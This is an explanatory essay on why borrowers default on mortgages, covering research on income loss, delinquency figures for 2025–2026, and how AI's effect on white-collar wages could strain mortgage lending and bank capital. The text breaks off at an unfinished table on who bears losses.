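Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, linked mortgage records to bank account records for 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase borrowers. This let them follow income month by month up to a default, which they defined as three missed payments. They still had to decide what drop in income counts as a reason to default, including whether 10% is enough and whether the drop has to last three months.

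They avoided choosing a cutoff by using a comparison group, people who defaulted although their homes were worth more than they owed. These borrowers had no reason to walk away from the house, so Ganong and Noel assumed that a life event had stopped them from paying. The fall in their income shows what such a default looks like in bank records. The researchers then compared it with the fall among underwater defaulters. In simplified form,

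strategic share = 1 − (income drop of underwater defaulters / income drop of above-water defaulters),

where each drop is relative to similar borrowers who kept paying. If income fell by 20% in the comparison group and by 10% among underwater defaulters, half of the underwater defaults would be strategic. In the data, the two groups' incomes fell by almost the same amount, and Ganong and Noel put the strategic share at 6% at most.

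To split the other 94%, they estimated how much negative equity itself raises default, using regions where house prices have historically been more volatile. Of all underwater defaults, 70% were pure cash-flow defaults and 24% were double-trigger ones. By this estimate, eliminating negative equity would have prevented 30% of the defaults, and eliminating the life events would have prevented 94%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because removing either cause prevents a double-trigger default.

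The share of defaults that were strategic was close to zero in every year from 2008 to 2015, and there was little sign of strategic default until borrowers owed more than twice what their homes were worth. The main limitation is that everyone in the sample banked with one company. The method also assumes that nobody with positive equity defaults by choice. That seems reasonable, and the result changed little after correcting for errors in the estimated home values.

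An earlier report from the bank's own research institute, *Falling Behind* (2018) by Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao, supports this finding. Default closely followed a substantial loss of income among borrowers with high and low payment burdens alike, and families with little savings were more likely to default. This weakens the case for relying on the debt-to-income ratio, which measures the payment burden at closing. Lenders also consider savings in a mortgage application, but give them less weight than income.

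*Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, by Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families for decades, to estimate what each household could afford between 2009 and 2013. It found that losing a job raised the likelihood of default as much as a 35% fall in home equity. It also found far more strategic default than Ganong and Noel did, estimating that over 38% of defaulting households could have paid the mortgage without cutting their consumption.

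The two studies differ mainly in measurement. A survey can easily miss part of a household's trouble, such as a bonus that didn't arrive or money owed to a relative, and the household then looks as if it could have paid. Ganong and Noel reanalyzed the same survey with their comparison-group method and again found little strategic default, so their estimate is probably closer to the truth. Both studies found that losing a job has a large effect on default.

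### Most people who lose a job keep paying

Defaulters have usually lost income, but most unemployed borrowers don't default. *Individual and Local Effects of Unemployment on Mortgage Defaults*, a working paper based on the same family survey, reports an average default rate of 2.4% for employed borrowers and 8.5% for unemployed ones. Part of the gap has other causes, since people who lose jobs may have had less money to begin with. Controlling for such differences narrows the gap to 4 percentage points, and accounting for the fact that unemployment isn't random narrows it to 3.

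For the example couple, three more percentage points would raise the assumed probability of default from 2% to 5% a year. With the same 25% loss given default, the expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $5,000 a year, or from 0.5% to 1.25% of the balance. A lender could easily absorb that increase for one borrower in 25 but would struggle if it applied to one in four.

A German estimate is smaller. Möhlmann and Vogel (2024), in *Late payments on mortgage loans and unemployment*, compared the same people before and after a job loss and found that the chance of missing a mortgage payment rose by two percentage points. The effect grew with the length of unemployment and was stronger in households with heavier debt payments. The two-point figure isn't directly comparable with the American estimates, because late payments are a milder problem than default and German unemployment benefits last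 longer than most American ones. The growth of the effect over time does suggest that an average over all job losses, many of them short, understates the risk for someone who is out of work for a year. Möhlmann and Vogel returned to the subject in a 2025 conference paper, *When unemployment hits mortgage loans*.

Many people keep paying after their wages stop. Some have another earner in the household, others use benefits, savings or help from relatives, and many spend less. If the couple cut their living costs from $3,500 to $2,500, their savings would last seven months instead of 4.8. In a 2013 paper, Gerardi and three coauthors found that more than 80% of unemployed households with less than two months of mortgage payments in savings were still up to date on their mortgages.

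### Which payments people miss first

People who lose their wages can also borrow to keep up their loan payments. In *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (2020), Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips linked credit bureau records to employment records and found that people keep substantial access to credit after a layoff. Those with room left under their credit limits borrow more, while those without it tend to default and reduce their debts.

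If the couple has $10,000 of unused credit, that and their savings would carry them into about the eighth month. But borrowing it all would add a minimum payment of roughly $300 a month from then on.

*Consumers' Path to Mortgage Delinquency*, a Bank of Canada staff study by Zhao, Witts and Xiao (2026), shows how this sort of borrowing ends for households that do fall behind. They used monthly credit records from 2015 to 2024 that cover about 80% of Canadian household mortgages. They found borrowers whose mortgage became at least 30 days late after two years in good standing, grouped them by the month it happened, and traced their other debts back from that month. They compared these borrowers with random samples of borrowers who had stayed current.

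Borrowers who later fell behind on their mortgages began using more of their card limits and credit lines about two years before their first missed mortgage payment. One to two years before it, they started missing payments on other debts, first credit cards, then car loans, home equity lines and other credit. Both trends sped up in the last six months before the missed mortgage payment. The share behind on a card rose by as much as 20 percentage points in a year, while card use in the comparison group stayed flat. Bank of Canada (2026), a plain-language summary, reports that close to 450,000 of 9 million borrowers missed a mortgage payment at some point in the ten years.

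Households pay the mortgage first because they can lose the home if they miss payments, while an unpaid card brings fees, collection calls and a worse credit score. A mortgage lender that watches only its own loans therefore notices a borrower's trouble after card lenders do. Zhao and colleagues built a model that uses card use, card arrears and the credit score to estimate the chance of a late mortgage payment in the next six months. They fitted it to data from 2015 to 2019, and its predictions stayed close to actual late-payment rates through 2024.

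Credit records don't show income, so it's unclear how many of the households in the study had lost a job. A two-year run-up looks more like gradual financial strain than a layoff. The example couple's income drops on a single day, so they would probably go through the same stages in well under a year. An early-warning model based on average borrowers might therefore give their lender much less notice.

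### Selling the house, and when that stops working

A borrower with enough equity can sell the home and repay the loan in full, so the lender loses nothing. Suppose the couple sells for the original $500,000 and selling costs take 6%. They receive $470,000, repay the $400,000 loan (slightly less by then) and keep about $70,000. If they then rent somewhere for $2,000 a month, their monthly shortfall falls to $2,000, which the $70,000 alone would cover for almost three years.

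Because of selling costs, a smaller fall in price than the loan-to-value ratio suggests can leave borrowers unable to repay by selling. The couple can repay the full loan only if the house sells for at least $425,500, which allows for a 15% fall in price instead of 20%. If they had put down 5% and borrowed $475,000, selling at the purchase price would have left them $5,000 short on the day they moved in. A wave of forced sales can also push down prices across a whole market, so that many borrowers at once can no longer repay by selling.

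The couple may also run out of time to sell. A sale can take several months, and they have less than five months of savings. They might not list the house right away, because most people who lose a job expect to find another. Ganong and Noel note that it is hard to sell a home quickly and that people without a job often can't borrow against one, which helps explain why missed payments are common even among borrowers with positive equity. A lender that would have given the couple a home equity line while both were working will want proof of income once one of them isn't. Home equity protects the lender much better than the household if the household can't turn it into cash in time.

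### Savings can't replace a lower wage

Savings have to cover the monthly shortfall for as long as it lasts, so the amount needed is

savings needed = monthly shortfall × number of months.

If the larger earner is out of work for three months and then returns to the old salary, the couple needs 3 × $3,128 = $9,384, which they have. Once both are working again, they have $2,872 a month left after debts and living costs, ignoring tax, so they can replace the $9,384 in a little over three months.

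Now suppose the new job pays $2,500 a month instead of $6,000. Household income is then $6,500, and the monthly shortfall falls from $3,128 to $628. After three months without work, the household has $5,616 in savings left, enough to cover the smaller shortfall for about nine months. Covering it for the roughly 28 years left on the loan would take about $211,000. The savings only give them time to arrange a smaller payment, a cheaper house or a better-paid job.

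If their pay fell only to $3,500 a month, as in the earlier example, they would have $372 left after debts and living costs, but payroll tax alone would be more than that.

When a job ends, a couple with a mortgage may not know whether the old pay will come back. If it will, they should spend their savings to keep the house. If it won't, they should sell before they use up the savings and fall behind on payments. If they wait six months to find out, they may lose both the savings and the clean credit record they would need to rent or borrow.

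Research suggests that workers who lose a job because their employer closes or cuts staff often earn less for years afterward. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed Pennsylvania workers with at least six years at the same firm who left shrinking employers in the 1980s. Years later, they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's losses over the twenty years after a mass layoff, counting later years for less. The average loss was worth 1.4 years of earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

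For the larger earner, who made $72,000 a year and had $15,000 in savings, those two figures would be about $101,000 and $202,000. The second figure matters more when many borrowers could lose income at once, because workers seem to lose about twice as much income from the same layoff when many other people are out of work. Lenders would then face more job losses and a larger loss of income from each one.

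A 25% cut to the larger earner's pay wouldn't necessarily lead the couple to default. That earner would still make $4,500 a month and the household $8,500, comfortably above the $7,128 they spend, at least before tax. The second income helps a great deal, because if one person had earned the whole $10,000, the same percentage cut would leave $7,500, and the household would be close to a shortfall for as long as the loan lasted.

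The more recent *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) partly explains why earnings stay low. Among people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession, earnings stayed down mainly because hourly pay dropped and recovered slowly, and more than half of the pay loss came from losing a job that had suited them unusually well. These studies mostly cover people with years of service at one employer, so they probably overstate the loss for a typical person who loses a job. It is also unclear how well they apply to job losses caused by AI. A displaced steelworker's skills were still worth something at another mill, if one was hiring, while AI might lower the value of a skill at every employer at about the same time.

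### Who is behind on payments in late 2026

With unemployment at 4.1% in October, US households are mostly keeping up. Derby reported that about 5% of household debt was in some stage of delinquency in the third quarter, up 0.3 points from the second and similar to the years before the pandemic. The differences between types of loan are large. The New York Fed calculates the share of balances that become seriously delinquent, meaning at least 90 days late, at an annual rate:

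| Type of debt | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 1.29% | 1.52% |
| Home equity lines of credit | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| Car loans | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| Credit cards | 6.93% | 6.97% |
| Student loans | 12.88% | 7.83% |
| Other | 5.42% | 5.19% |
| All | 2.91% | 2.57% |

The student loan figure for 2025 was unusually high because missed payments had just returned to credit reports after a long pause. The credit card figure fell slightly to 6.9% in the third quarter of 2026, still above the 5.2% from before the pandemic.

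Credit cards look much worse when measured by the share of balances at least 90 days late. That share rose from 7.6% in late 2022 to 12.8% in early 2026, according to *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026), a post by Lee, Mangrum and colleagues on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. They traced the rise to old debts that lenders had already written off but kept reporting for longer. The rate of new delinquencies is the better guide to whether households are getting into trouble now, and it had been fairly stable for almost two years.

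Mortgage delinquency varies widely by loan type. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, counts a loan as delinquent from the first missed payment. In its third-quarter survey, which McBride (2026) reproduces in *MBA: Mortgage Delinquencies Increased in Q3 2026*, the overall rate was 4.42%, up from 3.99% a year earlier. The rate was 2.73% for conventional loans, which have no government insurance or guarantee, 5.00% for loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and 11.74% for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which accepts smaller down payments and lower credit scores. Many FHA borrowers therefore have tight budgets and little equity, which makes them the least able to sell. Marina Walsh, the association's head of industry analysis, said that recent cuts to mortgage relief programs might also be adding to the pressure.

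Delinquency also varies with income. *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that the share of mortgage balances becoming seriously delinquent in the lowest-income quarter of zip codes rose from about 0.5% in 2021 to nearly 3.0% in late 2025, while it stayed low in the highest-income quarter. *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026) reports that 10.3% of card balances in the lowest-income neighborhoods became seriously delinquent over the past year, against 4.4% in the wealthiest. Better-off borrowers have larger savings, but they have also mostly kept their jobs, so their low delinquency rates may be a poor guide to how they would cope without a wage.

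The same New York Fed post on mortgages compared counties by the one-year change in their unemployment rate. The rate of new serious delinquency rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points in the counties where unemployment rose most, against about 0.2 points where it was flat or falling. Delinquency also rose more where house prices fell, but that link was weaker. This pattern fits the cash-flow account, although county averages can't show whether the people who fell behind were the ones who had lost their jobs.

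## Which borrowers' wages are exposed to AI

Mortgage delinquency rises most where unemployment rises, but unemployment across the US has been falling. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports a rate of 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay was only 3.0% higher than a year before, while *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that prices had risen 3.7%. The unemployment rate fell because the labor force shrank, by about 178,000 people in the month and by 1 million over the year.

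Economists disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work have it. Gould pointed to slower wage growth and downward revisions of the September and October job counts in *A weakening labor market*, a post for the Economic Policy Institute. Carbonaro collected three forecasts of unemployment in 2027, of 4.1%, 4.3% and 4.5%, none of which implies a broad loss of wages. The unemployment rate excludes borrowers who have lost their wages and stopped looking for work, but much of the decline in the labor force probably comes from retirement and lower immigration.

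Pay that lags behind prices also does less harm to a borrower with a fixed-rate mortgage than one might expect. With a 3% raise, the example couple would earn $300 more a month. Their $4,100 in living costs, property tax and insurance would rise by about $152 and their loan payments would stay the same, leaving them $148 more each month before tax. A household that spends its whole income on rent and food would fall behind with the same raise.

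### Young workers in exposed jobs

The national figures could hide losses in particular occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the degree to which AI can do an occupation's tasks.

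The sample showed no widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed of the five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

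The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from layoffs or resignations. Firms have also adjusted headcount more than base pay. Most people who already had an exposed job have therefore kept the job and salary that a lender verified.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It narrows when they control for the education an occupation requires, though that is hard to interpret because AI may affect educated workers through the kind of work they do. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is an unlikely explanation. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat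 or rising in those where they mostly use it to help with tasks, especially among experienced workers.

Chief executives at payments companies such as Block and Bolt have cited AI as a reason for layoffs, but Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, said there was no systematic evidence of AI taking jobs (Pizzolato 2026, *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*). Her view is consistent with the payroll data on the whole workforce but harder to reconcile with the data on the youngest workers.

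Few people aged 22 to 25 have a mortgage, and the typical American buys a first home well after thirty. Among workers aged 35 to 40, employment in the sample grew by 11%. So these data show no sign that many mortgage holders have lost their wages to AI. The data can't rule out smaller losses, because they show how many jobs there are but don't follow individual workers. If a firm replaces a laid-off 45-year-old accountant with another of the same age, the number of jobs stays the same, but the first accountant may be missing payments. The sample also leaves out firms that closed.

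Young workers' losses would first affect student loans, car loans and credit cards, the debts they are more likely to have. Mortgages could be affected later, as fewer people reach thirty with savings and a steady record of pay. Existing borrowers would be at risk sooner if a hiring slowdown spread to experienced workers. Even if layoffs stayed rare, someone who lost a job for an ordinary reason would then be out of work for longer.

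### What an exposure score measures

Researchers usually measure an occupation's exposure by judging which of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Anderson and Kogler of RiskSpan, a firm that sells mortgage risk analysis, use scores from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Each score is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help a person finish in half the time or less. Computer and mathematical work scores highest at 75%, and construction scores lowest at 5.6%. The AI company Anthropic instead tracks which tasks people use its model Claude for, and whether they hand the task over or get help with it.

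Scores of occupations' exposure to AI broadly agree. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, two common measures had a correlation of 0.83 across occupations (1 would be a perfect match). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compared several methods and found that the best-known ones rate higher-skilled occupations as the most exposed. Among lower-skilled occupations, sales and office support have notably high scores. Some measures differ, such as one built from patents that also rates production work as exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* also found that more exposed jobs tend to be less tedious, dirty and risky, even within the same broad family of occupations.

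An exposure score doesn't predict whether a worker will lose her job. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for half of her work, she can finish a week's work in three quarters of a week. Her firm could dismiss a quarter of its accountants, or keep them all and serve a third more clients. Her exposure score is the same in both cases, but if the firm takes on more clients, she may get a raise. The score gives a lender reason to consider what would happen if AI replaced people in that occupation, but little evidence of how likely that is.

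### The safest borrowers may be the most exposed

Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) argue in *The Safe-Tail Paradox* that the borrowers whom scoring models class as safest are also the ones whose wages are most exposed to AI. If AI did replace many exposed workers, the damage to lenders would fall in this "safe tail", the end of the range of borrowers where defaults have been rare.

Credit scores and AI exposure scores tend to be high for the same people. A bank's scoring model gives better ratings to people with stable jobs and high incomes, because such borrowers seldom defaulted in the past. They tend to have salaried jobs that require a degree, and much of their work consists of reading, writing, calculating or programming, which AI does well. A roofer with seasonal pay gets a worse credit rating but has hardly any exposure to AI. College graduates have generally lost their jobs less often than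 other workers in recessions, so a model fitted to those years doesn't mark them down.

An ordinary stress test, which estimates how loans would perform in a bad scenario, makes the same assumption. It raises the national unemployment rate and spreads the new defaults according to past patterns, so most of them fall on borrowers who already looked weak. Hurlin and Pérignon designed a test that works borrower by borrower. Such a test gives each borrower an exposure to AI, assumes a level of AI adoption, and uses both to estimate how much income the borrower would lose through unemployment or lower pay. The lost income raises the borrower's probability of default, which raises the capital that the bank must hold.

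The test used a synthetic portfolio calibrated to the French residential mortgage market. As AI adoption intensified, capital requirements rose six times as much in the safest class as in the riskiest. French lenders decide mainly on the ratio of debt payments to income, according to BNP Paribas' *Home loans in France* (2026), which credits that practice for the country's historically low default rates. Because they rely so heavily on income, French lenders have more to lose if it proves unreliable.

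A synthetic portfolio consists of artificial loans that resemble real ones on average. Researchers can use it to work out the consequences of an assumption without access to a bank's files, but they can't use it to test whether the assumption is true, because no borrower in it has lost a job to AI. Real households may combine exposure, savings and a partner's income differently from the artificial ones, which matters because a couple of lawyers with two years of savings may be highly exposed and still very unlikely to default. French unemployment benefits also last longer than most American ones, so the same job losses could do more harm in the US.

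### How the capital formula works

Part of the sixfold gap comes from the capital formula itself. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders that absorbs losses. Under the Basel rules, an international standard for bank regulation, a bank with its supervisor's permission can set the capital for a mortgage from its own estimates of risk. The formula is

capital = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD].

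PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the loss given default. R is a correlation, which the rules fix at 0.15 for home loans. N gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value, and G converts a share back into a value.

In the formula, each borrower's financial health next year follows a bell curve with an average of 0, and the borrower defaults if it falls below a threshold. With a 0.5% probability of default, the threshold is G(0.005) = −2.576, because 0.5% of the curve lies below that point.

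A borrower's financial health has two parts, which correspond to common and individual income risk. R sets the weight of the common part. The formula assumes a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, which puts the common part at 3.090 below average. With a weight of √0.15, this lowers everyone's financial health by 1.197. The remaining steps calculate how many borrowers would default in that year, subtract the defaults that the bank expects anyway and should cover through its interest rates, and multiply by the loss on each one. The table shows two cases with a loss given default of 20%.

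| Step | PD of 0.5% | PD of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold, G(PD) | −2.576 | −1.881 |
| Add 1.197 for the bad year | −1.379 | −0.684 |
| Divide by √0.85, or 0.922 | −1.496 | −0.742 |
| Share of borrowers who default that year, N | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| Subtract the expected defaults | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Multiply by 20% to get the capital | 1.2% | 4.0% |

On a $400,000 mortgage, the bank needs about $5,000 of capital in the first case and $15,900 in the second. The probability of default has risen sixfold and the capital slightly more than threefold.

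The same increase in the probability of default (PD) raises required capital more for safe loans than for risky ones. Adding half a percentage point to a PD of 0.5% raises capital by 0.76 points, from about 1.25% of the loan to 2.01%. Adding it to a PD of 5% raises capital by only 0.26 points, from 5.27% to 5.53%. If the safe loans were also twice as exposed, so that their PD rose by half a point and the risky loans' PD by a quarter point, the increase in capital would be 5.7 times as large for the safe loans. These inputs are made up, but they show that a modest difference in exposure can produce a much larger difference in added capital. The risky loans would still need far more capital in total.

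The rise in PD from 0.5% to 3% is very large by the standard of past job losses. In the American survey data, losing a job raised a borrower's probability of default by about 3 percentage points. At that rate, five in six borrowers would have to lose their jobs to raise the average PD by 2.5 points. If one in ten lost a job, the PD would rise only to 0.8% and the capital to about 1.7%. Displacement by AI could do more damage than those earlier job losses if people stayed out of work for longer or couldn't sell their homes, and a scenario that reaches 3% has to assume something of that kind.

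The fixed correlation (R) may be a bigger weakness than the probability of default (PD). R is 0.15 whether a bank lends to a mix of nurses, plumbers and programmers or only to programmers. If AI cut the pay of many office workers at once, the safest borrowers would be more likely to default together than the formula implies. With R at 0.30 and the PD still at 0.5%, the required capital would be 2.8%, more than double the requirement at an R of 0.15.

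Better scoring models would not necessarily help, because a model that predicted past defaults more accurately might class salaried office workers as safer still. Fraisse and Hurlin (2024), in *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire (IRB)*, conclude that machine learning could improve the predictions of these internal models and in some cases lower capital requirements. However, the EU is phasing in an "output floor", which stops a bank's own models from pushing its total capital requirement too far below the standard one. Humblot (2026), in *Crédit en zone euro*, expects it to affect home loans in particular. A bank at the floor would already hold some of the extra capital for exposed borrowers.

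### A stress test by city

Anderson and Kogler ran a test on about 500,000 real American non-QM loans worth $196 billion in total, using where each borrower lives instead of the borrower's job. A non-QM loan is a mortgage outside the qualified-mortgage definition, often made to someone with irregular income. Lenders had bundled these loans into 810 deals and sold them to investors.

The two authors did not try to predict how many jobs AI would eliminate. They took the rise in unemployment and the fall in house prices from the financial crisis of 2007–09 and kept the national totals, but moved the damage to the cities with the highest AI exposure. They estimated each city's exposure by weighting the Brookings scores by the number of people in each occupation. RiskSpan's credit model then projected every loan's performance with and without the shock:

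| Projected over the life of the loans | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share that defaults | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Share of the balance lost | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Losses grow faster than defaults because the loss given default also rises, from roughly 14% in the baseline to 30% in the scenario (the second row divided by the first).

Loans with larger down payments defaulted less often. Among loans with a loan-to-value ratio of 40% or less, defaults rose from 0.96% to 2.24%. Above 80%, they rose from 5.97% to 12.62%. Less than 5% of balances had ratios above 80% and about half had ratios below 60%, so these mortgages are much better protected than those of the mid-2000s.

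In Anderson and Kogler's scenario, defaults rose by more than 8 percentage points in Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, and by 2.6 points in Riverside, California. They acknowledge that this pattern follows from how they built the scenario, so it is not evidence that AI will hurt those cities most. The comparison with 2008 is more useful, because today's most exposed cities had more moderate losses then than the worst-hit cities, such as Las Vegas, Phoenix and Miami. A lender that judges a city's risk by its record in the last crisis could misjudge which cities are most at risk.

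Spreading loans across cities helped somewhat. Each deal contained loans from many places, so deals differed much less than cities did. A bank that keeps its loans and lends mostly around Seattle lacks this protection. But the total shock is fixed here, so the national loss would be the same however investors spread the loans.

RiskSpan has a commercial interest in the subject. In the article, it advises investors to "act now", offers to analyze their portfolios and announces a new credit model for non-QM loans. That does not make the arithmetic wrong, and RiskSpan says that AI could make exposed workers more productive instead of replacing them. But RiskSpan chose the size of the shock, and a shock half as large would have made the article much less striking.

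### Missed payments and loan prices so far

Delinquencies have so far risen mainly among people with lower incomes, as the figures by zip code showed, and the Philadelphia Fed found the same after adjusting for changes in who was borrowing. If AI were already weakening the safest borrowers, their delinquency rates should be rising faster than other people's. Young borrowers also drove the rise in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Consumer Delinquencies Jump to Highest in Almost a Decade* (2026). They include the workers with the fewest openings in jobs exposed to AI, but they also have many of the student loans that had just returned to credit reports, so the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

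No published study yet seems to link a household's AI exposure to its missed payments or the interest rate it pays. A related European Central Bank working paper by Cantarella and Kavonius, *The heterogeneous impact of labor market shifts on household mortgage-taking*, found that shifts in the mix of occupations reduced mortgage holding among households with stable jobs and growing incomes, possibly because they give up more by settling in one place when their prospects are good. That result doesn't show which borrowers repay.

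The closest evidence on how lenders assess AI exposure is about companies. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the euro area's credit register, which records each bank's own estimate of the probability that a company will default. After ChatGPT came out, banks in four large countries lowered that estimate by about 5% for private companies in highly exposed industries, for example from 2% to 1.9%. The banks apparently expected AI to help those industries, though less so for companies that depend heavily on labor.

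When a firm uses AI to do the same work with fewer people, it becomes a safer borrower, but the workers it lays off become riskier ones. A bank that lends to both could update only its estimate of the firm's risk, because it gets regular accounts from the firm but hears nothing about the employee's job after making the loan. This is a possible consequence of the study's findings, which don't cover households.

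In an op-ed for the trade magazine The Banker, Hurlin and Pérignon called for stress tests that include borrowers' occupations (summarized in HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*). Banks would first need usable data. Anderson and Kogler used location instead of occupation because mortgage records on occupation were not complete or detailed enough. US mortgage applications ask for the borrower's employer and job title, but a title such as "manager" or "analyst" could describe many occupations, and lenders rarely update it. Credit bureaus don't supply reliable occupation data either. To run the test, a lender would have to match titles to standard occupations, refresh them every year or so from payroll databases, and accept the fair-lending risk if it used the result to set prices. Using the result only to decide how much capital to hold would avoid most of that legal risk,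 since no applicant would get a worse offer because of their job.

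## What a broad fall in labor income would do to household lending

If AI cut the pay of many borrowers at once, lenders and house buyers would react, and their reactions could hurt households whose pay had not changed. This is still a scenario, and the case that it would end in a mortgage crisis is a chain of six claims:

1. Many borrowers lose income at the same time, and for years.
2. Records of past repayment stop predicting who will repay, so lenders can't rank applicants.
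3. Lenders count less of each applicant's income and make smaller loans.
4. House prices fall because buyers can borrow less.
5. Owners who have lost their pay can no longer sell for enough to repay the loan.
6. The losses reach banks, mortgage insurers, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the FHA and taxpayers.

### Lost pay and outdated records

Job losses alone would probably not cause a crisis. If unemployment among borrowers rose from 4% to 10%, and each job loss raised the borrower's chance of default by the 3 percentage points found in the American survey data, the average default rate would rise by 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 points, for example from 2% to about 2.2% a year. Even if the effect were five times as large because people stayed out of work for years, the rate would reach only 2.9%.

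Lenders would also be slow to notice that borrowers had become riskier. Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 office workers and 1,000 building workers, and expects 5 of the office workers and 20 of the building workers to default each year. If AI raised defaults among the office workers to 30 a year, the bank would see the increase only after those borrowers had used up their savings and missed several payments. Until then, it would keep offering office workers its best rates.

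Lenders could still rank applicants if wages became unreliable, because savings, a large down payment and a second income from a different line of work would still make a household safer. They would rely less on wages and more on everything else, roughly as they did in the pandemic. In April 2020 JPMorgan Chase began requiring most new mortgage customers to have a credit score of at least 700 and a 20% down payment. An industry source in Mortgage Professional America's *Why AI could spark a US housing market slowdown* recalls that lenders also checked, within ten days of funding a loan, whether the borrower still had a job. The source says such checks went away once jobs returned, but worries that jobs lost to AI won't return.

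### Smaller loans and lower prices

A lender that considers wages unreliable can choose to count only part of them as income. If it caps the monthly payment at a fixed share of income, counting 20% less income cuts the largest payment by 20%. The largest loan also falls by 20%, because the loan is proportional to the payment at a given interest rate and term.

The cut is larger when the limit covers all debts, because the borrower's other bills don't shrink:

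largest loan = (limit × counted income − other monthly bills) / monthly payment per dollar borrowed.

At 6.5% over 30 years, each dollar borrowed costs $0.00632 a month. With a 45% limit, the example couple's $10,000 of income and $1,100 of other bills (property tax, insurance and existing debts) would support a loan of about $538,000. If the lender counted only $8,000 of their income, the largest loan would be about $396,000, or 26% less, even though neither of them had lost any pay.

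House prices would fall by less than that. A buyer who has $100,000 in cash and can borrow at most $400,000 can bid $500,000. If the maximum loan falls by 20%, the buyer can bid $420,000, which is 16% less. Many buyers also borrow less than the maximum. The couple needed $400,000, so a limit of $396,000 would leave them only $4,000 short.

A two-point fall in mortgage rates would also make up for lenders counting 20% less income. It would cut the monthly payment on a $400,000 loan by almost a fifth, from $2,528 at 6.5% to $2,027 at 4.5%. The Federal Reserve doesn't set mortgage rates directly, and in late 2026 it had little reason to push them down, with prices up 3.7% over the year. A collapse in wages would probably lower inflation and give the Fed a reason to push rates down.

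House prices might also hold up because few owners want to sell and give up a cheap mortgage. Many Americans have fixed-rate mortgages at or below 3%, while new ones cost 6% to 7%. Citi cites a Federal Housing Finance Agency working paper which estimated that the probability of a sale falls by more than 18% for each percentage point by which the market rate exceeds the owner's rate. Lower rates would weaken this support for prices, so it can't be added in full to the benefit of a rate cut.

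Demand for houses could drop before any owner defaults. In WTOP's *If AI replaces white-collar workers, what happens when they can’t pay* (2026), Greg Willett, chief economist at the rental insurance firm LeaseLock, expects AI to take entry-level jobs first and send some young workers back to their parents' homes. Few of them have mortgages, but they would have been the buyers of starter homes a few years later.

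### When a sale no longer repays the loan

A fall in house prices raises every borrower's loan-to-value ratio. If someone owes $90 on a house worth $100 and the price drops by 20%, the ratio rises from 90% to 112.5% (90 / 80). The table applies this calculation to a house that cost $500,000, with selling costs of 6%. It leaves out any principal already repaid.

| Loan | Starting ratio | Ratio after a 20% price fall | Cash left if the price falls 10% | Cash left if the price falls 20% |
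|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 60% | 75% | $123,000 | $76,000 |
| $400,000 | 80% | 100% | $23,000 | −$24,000 |
| $450,000 | 90% | 112.5% | −$27,000 | −$74,000 |
| $475,000 | 95% | 118.75% | −$52,000 | −$99,000 |

Few people default only because they are underwater, so defaults depend mainly on how many underwater households have also lost income. Suppose 10 borrowers in 100 have lost their pay and 30 in 100 are underwater. If the two were unrelated, about 3 would be in both groups. If all the layoffs happened in cities where they had also pushed home prices down, all 10 could be. Laid-off borrowers can sell their homes and repay their loans if local prices hold, but they may face foreclosure if many of their neighbors are also laid off and selling.

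### Who would bear the losses

The owner's equity absorbs losses first. After that, it depends on who made, bought or insured the loan.

| Loan | Who loses next | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
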